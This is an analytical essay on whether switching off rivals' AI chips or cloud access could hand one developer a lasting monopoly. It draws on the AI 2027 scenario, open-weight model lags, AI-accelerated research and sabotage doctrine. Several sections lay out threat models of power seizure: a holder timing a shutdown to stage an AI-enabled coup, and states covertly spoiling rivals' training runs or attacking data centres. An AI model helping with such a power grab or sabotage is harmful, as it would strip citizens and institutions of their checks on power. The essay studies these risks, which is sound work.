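Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, where an American order would not switch them off. NVIDIA's influence there has also shrunk. Epoch AI's survey of chip owners found that Huawei overtook NVIDIA during 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated speed. Smuggled NVIDIA chips add an uncertain amount. One estimate is that over 100,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, which is significant compared with China's million chips but tiny compared with the total that American companies own. Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries, and American officials could have many of those switched off through the cloud companies.

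*AI 2027* shows how a competitor out of reach changes the choice between denying rivals their hardware and seizing it. The scenario follows a race between OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, DeepCent has 10%, and American companies together have 70%. The White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from America's trailing AI companies and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens the American lead.

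In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, and DeepCent catches up. The President then uses the Act to close the AI projects of the five strongest trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute rises to 50%. Another 20% is American-owned but isn't transferred, because it is scattered among small clusters, used for critical work or too hard to secure.

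Closing the five projects is denial, while transferring their chips is much closer to seizure. The transfer is also partly a merger, since the companies' leaders agree not to sue and to accept token payments in return for places in OpenBrain's new management. *AI 2027* warns in a note that forcing the transfer on unwilling chief executives would be a "huge political and legal nightmare". That supports the claim that seizure is difficult, although its authors chose the scenario's events and numbers.

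The scenario's figures also show why the President would want to take the five companies' chips as well as shut the companies down. If the chips had merely gone idle, OpenBrain would still have had 20% against DeepCent's 10%. Transferring them to OpenBrain gives it a five-to-one advantage. Switching off domestic rivals' hardware can remove those rivals, but it does not improve the favoured developer's position against a foreign competitor that keeps running. A government that cares mainly about China would therefore have a reason to seize its domestic companies' compute rather than switch it off.

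Denial may still be useful against compute that is too scattered to transfer. Officials could not easily combine hundreds of small clusters into OpenBrain's training system, but cloud companies could suspend the accounts that use them. This would stop a small competitor from growing, though OpenBrain would not gain any chips.

Even with five times as much compute, OpenBrain is not the only developer at the frontier. By February 2028, its best AI multiplies the speed of AI research by 200, while DeepCent's multiplies it by 150, even though American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40% at that point. In this story there is one holder of frontier capability in America and two in the world. That would satisfy the third premise for a holder who wanted to dominate American politics, but not for one who wanted to dictate terms to China.

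OpenAI actually used about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not 20%, so it had less than twice as much as all of China. The five largest American owners together had about 14 times as much as China. A government that idled the other American chips instead of transferring them would give up roughly the difference between those two ratios.

### What stopped developers could still run

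A developer that lost 90% of its compute might still be able to compete. If OpenAI had lost that share at the end of 2025, it would have kept the equivalent of about 174,000 H100s, more than the 103,000 it had at the end of 2023, when it already served many millions of people. Its public services would have shrunk drastically, but its researchers would still have had its newest models to work with.

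A shutdown that reached 99% of OpenAI's chips would leave it about 17,000. That is still within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett gives for training a frontier model, though leftover chips scattered across several sites would be much less useful than a single cluster. To remove OpenAI from the frontier completely, a shutdown would need to reach nearly all its chips. The other option is to break up the remaining chips into groups too small for training and confiscate OpenAI's copies of the model, which starts to look like seizure.

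Other people also hold copies of very good models. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Once thousands of people have copies, no order to the developer can take them back. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026, measures how long ago a proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

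Earlier estimates are similar. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap at four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for the best open model in October, and a British government institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

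For most customers, a model three months behind the newest one is probably still at the frontier, since few businesses could name a task that only the newest model can do. This would make it hard for the holder of the newest model to charge monopoly prices. In a contest between an attacker and a defender, however, three months could matter a great deal, so the lead might come closer to ensuring that the holder wins such contests than to making it the only supplier of useful AI.

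Running an open-weight model still takes compute, and the best open models no longer run on modest hardware. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At one byte each, these take up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take 35 of them, which would cost about $1 million at mid-2025 prices. A company, university or criminal gang could afford that, but few households could.

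Smaller models are easier to run but lag further behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. The true lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. A licence system for data-centre chips would not cover these cards.

American officials could still make open models much harder to use by ordering the big American cloud companies, which host many of them, to stop immediately. Most businesses would then have to find a foreign host or buy their own machines, and Moonshot's experience suggests that foreign hosts would soon run out of capacity. Open weights therefore protect people who need a few copies much better than they protect a country that needs millions.

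A downloaded open model preserves today's capability, but it does not improve unless someone has the compute to train it further. The most capable open models now come mainly from Chinese developers. If those developers kept their chips, they could continue to publish new models for customers of the companies that were shut down. If a shutdown somehow reached China as well, the open models would gradually become obsolete while the holder continued training.

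Falling costs help stopped developers in a similar way. The price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. After another fall of that size, a developer left with a tenth of its compute could do what once required all of it. The holder could also do ten times as much with its compute, so their relative positions would stay the same. Cheaper AI can restore a hospital's service or a researcher's assistant, but it does not by itself help a stopped developer catch up.

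Models already in circulation pose a particular danger for a government that uses a cyberattack to justify a selective shutdown. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that attackers keep access to near-frontier AI even when a state loses the best models for its own defence. Attackers with copies on private machines could carry on after a shutdown, while banks and hospitals that relied on the four stopped companies would have to wait until the fifth had the capacity to serve them.

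## Whether the monopoly would last

Developers whose hardware is switched off keep their staff, methods and models, so they can resume work when the shutdown ends. The monopoly would last only if its holder pulled too far ahead for anyone to catch up, or used its temporary position to prevent anyone from trying.

### What a pause is worth

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If the holder kept to that pace and its rivals made no progress, it would gain about 0.7 points on them (14 × 18/365) in a shutdown as long as the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models, and 7 points in a six-month shutdown.

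A lead of 0.7 points is too small to detect, because Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, runs from 140.9 to 143.7. A lead of seven points is a real difference, only slightly smaller than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Whether the monopoly would last also depends on how capable the holder's models are at the start. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* scores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. A holder whose best model scored 162 would need about 15 weeks to catch up with the leader, even if the leader stopped improving.

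Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, included data on three unreleased Anthropic models. The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the index, against 179.4 for the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That gap of 6.9 points equals about six months of progress at the old pace. A developer with such a model in reserve could restart after a six-month shutdown and release a model about as good as the one an equally strong competitor was then selling, though the competitor would have a better one in reserve.

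### If AI speeds up AI research

The simple estimate assumes steady progress, but there is good evidence that progress has accelerated. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks in the second half of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

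The table applies these multipliers to the 14-point trend, again assuming that rivals make no progress. The multipliers may overstate the gains a little, because the trend already includes some of the faster period. The last row adds an invented assumption that the holder's speed doubles every six months as its AI gets better at research.

| Holder's progress | 18 days | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
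| 14 points a year | 0.7 | 7 | 14 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 1.3 | 13 | 27 |
| 1.9 times as fast, then doubling every six months | 1.4 | 19 | 58 |

In the last case, the lead keeps growing after the shutdown ends. Suppose the rivals restart after six months and then improve just as the holder did. They are 19 points behind when they restart. Six months later they have gained 19 points, but the holder has gained 58 since the shutdown began, so they trail by nearly 40. They are still six months behind, but the holder now makes twice as much progress in that time. Under the same assumption, an 18-day shutdown produces a lead of about five points a year later, which is still less than the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models.

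Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, takes compounding seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her reasoning also shows what a developer would lose if its hardware were switched off. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods, so doubling the pace of overall progress through better methods alone requires improving them more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. Research on methods needs labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research speed is proportional to the square root of their product, so speeding it up two or three times with the same compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally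 estimate that AI multiplies their work by about 12.

Under this formula, a developer that lost nine-tenths of its experimental compute would do research at √0.1, or 32%, of its former speed. If it also lost the AI help that made its labour ten times as productive, its speed would fall to 10%. The formula is crude, since it implies that research stops completely without chips, although researchers can think without a computer. But the holder would still have an advantage, because it would keep its AI researchers while the stopped developers lost theirs.

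The acceleration may have been a one-time gain from a change in training methods. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same methods a year later. If so, the gains are not compounding and the last row of the table is wrong.

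Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, is somewhere in between. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he accepts that extra labour has already roughly doubled progress without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. He thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. He also expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if it never becomes self-reinforcing. That speed-up would make a six-month shutdown worth 14 to 21 points.

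### Stored-up research

OpenAI's record is some of the best evidence on how a developer recovers from a period of slow progress. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

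This does not make a month of denying rivals their hardware seven times as valuable, because loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, as 机器之心 notes, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index because of its later training.

Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly three years earlier. OpenAI's president said the model behind the sudden improvement combined the results of two years of research. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, therefore suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas, and used computing capacity it already had. If so, a developer can fall behind in one part of the work for years and make up much of the gap in months.

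A stopped developer would be in a worse position than OpenAI was, because OpenAI had plenty of chips to test its ideas on in the meantime. Many ideas that look good on paper fail at the first experiment, but it seems likely that some good ones would still accumulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that under voluntary limits on training, developers would keep discovering methods they could not use, other companies might steal those methods, and anyone who later broke the limit could grow very quickly, perhaps almost back to the original trend.

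A company that restarts with excellent ideas and an old model would still have to train a new one, which sets a minimum delay. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw.

### How methods spread

Competitors copy each other quickly. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its score on Epoch AI's index 15 weeks later. In between, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a reasoning model and described how it had trained it. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic took about a year to adopt the same idea. Methods probably spread more slowly when nobody publishes them, and a monopolist would not publish its own.

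Anthropic thinks its methods would be useful to others. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Competitors can also learn from the monopoly holder's product through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its own system to teach smaller models to reason. If the holder sells its best model to the public, competitors can train on the model's answers, but keeping the model private means giving up the income. Rivals could collect answers during a shutdown, but they could not train on them until they got some chips back.

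Rivals might not need many chips to train competitive models. According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and better methods account for most recent progress. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. On these assumptions, the 174,000 H100s that OpenAI would have kept after losing 90% of its compute at the end of 2025 could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 17 days. The 17,000 left after a 99% loss would need about five and a half months. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, concludes that any scheme that depends on monitoring large clusters is weaker than its designers thought.

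Besides the final training run, developers use compute for failed experiments and for generating training data, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company with 17,000 chips could copy last year's frontier model more easily than it could develop a more advanced one.

Some methods also give large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% on a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Such techniques would hurt stopped developers with a few leftover chips, but they would also limit a holder that had stopped its rivals without gaining any of their hardware. Davidson guesses that they are only a small obstacle to AI research speeding itself up.

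Switching off rivals' hardware can produce a lead, but everything developers currently do tends to erode leads. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Gemini was closer to the frontier in October than at any time since February. Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174. To keep a lead in an industry like this, its holder probably has to change who can compete.

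### Customers, staff and money

A long shutdown could ruin a developer before it fell very far behind. Suppose it rents the equivalent of a million H100s at $2 an hour each, and its contracts still require it to pay. It would owe $48 million a day, or almost $9 billion over six months, with no revenue to cover it. A large parent company could absorb this. An independent developer would need investors who believed the shutdown was about to end.

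Customers would leave the rivals at once because they would have no choice, but they might not all come back. The business customers who worried about being associated with Anthropic in March could change models fairly easily, so they could return easily too. But some of them would spend the shutdown rebuilding their software around the holder's model, retraining staff and signing contracts for several years, and they would want a good reason to switch again.

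The loss of staff would be harder to reverse, since it weakens the stopped company and strengthens the holder. Researchers with no chips cannot do much research, and the only frontier developer still running would gladly hire them. They could change employers very quickly. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated him within days. Researchers who left would take their knowledge of methods with them, so the holder could gain much of what it would have gained by seizing the company, without forcing anyone to work for it.

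Some of the rivals' staff would refuse on principle to join the monopoly holder, or would wait for the courts to rule. Even so, a government serious about restoring competition after an emergency might have to stop the holder from recruiting during it.

### An emergency that officials keep renewing

American emergencies under the sanctions law typically last almost a decade, because a president can renew them alone. An AI shutdown could also be renewed repeatedly. Four consecutive six-month orders would let the monopoly holder gain 28 points at the old pace of progress. That is about the gap between GPT-6 Astra and o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and hardly anyone would pay for now.

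Each renewal would probably be easier to justify than the last, even if no official wanted a monopoly. The stopped companies could not run the tests that would show their models are safe, and their security systems would go out of date as attackers' tools improved. Officials would also get used to working with one developer, and might start to require the others to match its latest safeguards before restarting.

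However, the companies' investors, employees and former users would press for an end date, and they are a much larger and richer group than the foreign targets of most sanctions. A shutdown that began with a blackout would look odd two years after power returned. It seems most plausible that the shutdown would become permanent this way if incidents keep occurring, or if the public comes to fear AI so much that it prefers having only one company to watch.

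### Using the lead to take power

A temporary lead could become permanent if the holder used it to gain political or military control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make this argument most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Would-be dictators have always needed other people's cooperation, so soldiers who refuse to fire or civil servants who refuse to carry out orders can stop a coup. AI that can do the work of soldiers and civil servants removes that need.

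Exclusive access is one of three dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Advanced AI could be very good at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Several independent groups with such AI can use it to detect and resist each other's schemes, but if only one small group has it, its opponents have to rely on human advisers and older software. Davidson and his coauthors expect this concentration to come from rising costs, from governments merging AI projects, or from a leading project that greatly extends its lead once AI can do AI research. Within a project, a few executives or officials might also reserve the best systems for themselves, citing security.

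Selective denial is a faster way to reach the same position. It removes the other groups' AI on a date the holder chooses, so the holder can be ready when they are not. It also works with a smaller technical lead. A plotter whose model is only slightly better than everyone else's gains little by keeping it secret, but the size of the lead does not matter if the police, the courts and the newspapers all relied on models that have just gone offline.

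The main uncertainty is how long the holder would need. Breaking into an opponent's email could take hours, but building an army of drones takes factories, materials and many months, and until then the existing army can still arrest people. A coup during an 18-day shutdown would therefore need help from existing soldiers or police, much as coups always have. Opponents could also use open-weight models. The argument seems strongest for someone who already holds high office and needs AI mainly to get around officials who would object.

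The gain could be larger between countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state might gain weapons that let it overpower others without threatening their nuclear forces, such as a cyberweapon able to destroy critical infrastructure. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" if it could find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or shoot down any retaliatory strike. Nobody knows how large an AI lead a strategic monopoly would require, but seven points on a benchmark index is probably not enough, since models have gained far more than that since 2024 without upsetting the nuclear balance.

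### Sabotage by those left out

Other states might act before one state could establish a monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers already deter one another through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state looked likely to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by covertly spoiling its training runs and eventually by attacking its data centres. The paper argues that because sabotage is relatively easy, no state dares to seek such dominance. To keep this deterrence stable, it recommends that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let other states see enough of what happens inside.

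If they are right, switching off rivals could bring on the attack that the holder hoped to avoid. It would also make the attack simpler, because a saboteur who wanted to halt American AI would have to disrupt only one developer, rather than at least five today.

China's reaction would depend a good deal on whose chips were disabled. If Washington idled four American companies and left one running, China would face less American computing power and might quietly welcome the change. It would be more alarmed if the fifth company then took over the idle chips. Disabling chips inside China would be the sort of sabotage that MAIM describes, and Beijing would have strong reason to respond in kind.

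Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a state may not know how close its rival is to an AI breakthrough, or whether sabotage would do more than delay it. Kaplan's data support the doubt about knowing a rival's progress. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with nearly the same pretraining loss as the one it released in November, so outsiders' knowledge was about three months out of date. A state that misjudged its rival's progress might respond too late, or attack a project that posed no threat.

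This objection is weaker against selective denial, which is hard to hide. If four large companies went offline, every intelligence agency would notice, even if officials disagreed about what it meant. It is less clear whether sabotage could then stop the fifth company. If that company had prepared for its monopoly, it could spread its work over several sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere, and a government might hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country over a lead of a few months.

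A stopped company that expected never to restart could retaliate peacefully by publishing its model's weights, which would give the world a permanent copy. This would destroy most of the model's commercial value and might be dangerous or illegal, so directors would resist it while they still hoped to restart. It would become more attractive to them as the holder gave them less reason to hope.

### Buyers who fear a switch

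Suspicion of an off-switch already affects sales, even though nobody has shown that one exists. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied building in any backdoor, and wrote a few days later that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Over the following weeks, according to press reports, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

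It is hard to tell how much of this was fear. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, and accusing NVIDIA is a convenient way to encourage them. American export rules, quite apart from any off switch, had also made NVIDIA an unreliable supplier. But the accusation was convenient only because American legislators had made it believable. Kellerman expects that if China succeeds in building alternatives, the United States will gradually lose whatever power it gained from tracking and disabling chips.

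China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain, according to research that Stewart summarises in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

Europe has its own ambitions but has made less progress towards them. The European Union's Chips Act commits €43 billion to raising Europe's share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030. Kellerman cites an estimate that the share will reach only 11.7%, and the EU's own auditors think the Act will probably fall short of its target. In February 2025, the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each.

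Owning a data centre protects a country from a foreign cloud company closing its account. But most such data centres would be full of American hardware, so owning them would give much less protection against an off-switch inside the chips or a refusal to supply updates. Governments that speak of "sovereign" compute often have only protection from cloud companies in mind.

### Can the power be used only once?

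People who think the danger is exaggerated can argue that the power to switch off chips shrinks once someone uses it, or once buyers fear that someone will, because buyers then switch to other suppliers. The International Criminal Court switched suppliers for its office software. The argument is partly right, and the growth of the chip stock indicates how far it holds.

Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and at that pace the total stock doubles about as fast. If a buyer whose chips all contain a foreign off-switch keeps up with this growth and buys every new chip from safe suppliers, half of its compute will be free of the switch after nine months and three-quarters after 18. But safe suppliers may not have enough chips to sell. If the buyer can get only a fifth of its new chips from them, the protected share will be 10% after nine months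 and 15% after 18, and it will never pass 20%.

A holder of the switch that starts with a fifth of all compute has to stop about 97% of its rivals' compute to reach a 90% share, so rivals can prevent this by protecting a tenth of their compute. A tenth is far too little to keep most of a buyer's services running. As buyers who fear the switch protect more of their compute, the switch therefore loses its power to create a monopoly faster than its power to coerce.

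All this assumes that buyers have time to replace their chips. A large cluster can be built quickly when chips are available: xAI says it built one with 100,000 NVIDIA chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. But after a shutdown, every stopped company would be looking for chips at once, and any that switched to a different make would also have to adapt its software. A six-week crisis would be over before any replacements arrived, so the shutdown would have achieved its purpose even if customers abandoned the supplier afterwards.

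The prospect of losing customers deters NVIDIA, which would be risking nearly all its future sales, and governments that value their technology exports. It matters much less to a president who expects to hold on to power through the crisis, or to a thief with stolen keys, because either would need the switch to work only once.

Someone who can use the switch only once has to choose how long to keep rivals' hardware off. A few weeks gives a lead that competitors could erase by the next model release, while a year or more gives them time to find other chips, win in court or persuade a foreign government to help. The useful period lies in between, and faster AI research would widen it. Without that speedup, a holder needs a year to gain 14 points. If AI made research four times as fast, it would need three months, but chip factory construction would not speed up to match. Faster research would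 also let the stopped developers do more with their remaining chips if they learned the new methods, so a leak of those methods would then be a greater threat to the holder than a new chip factory.
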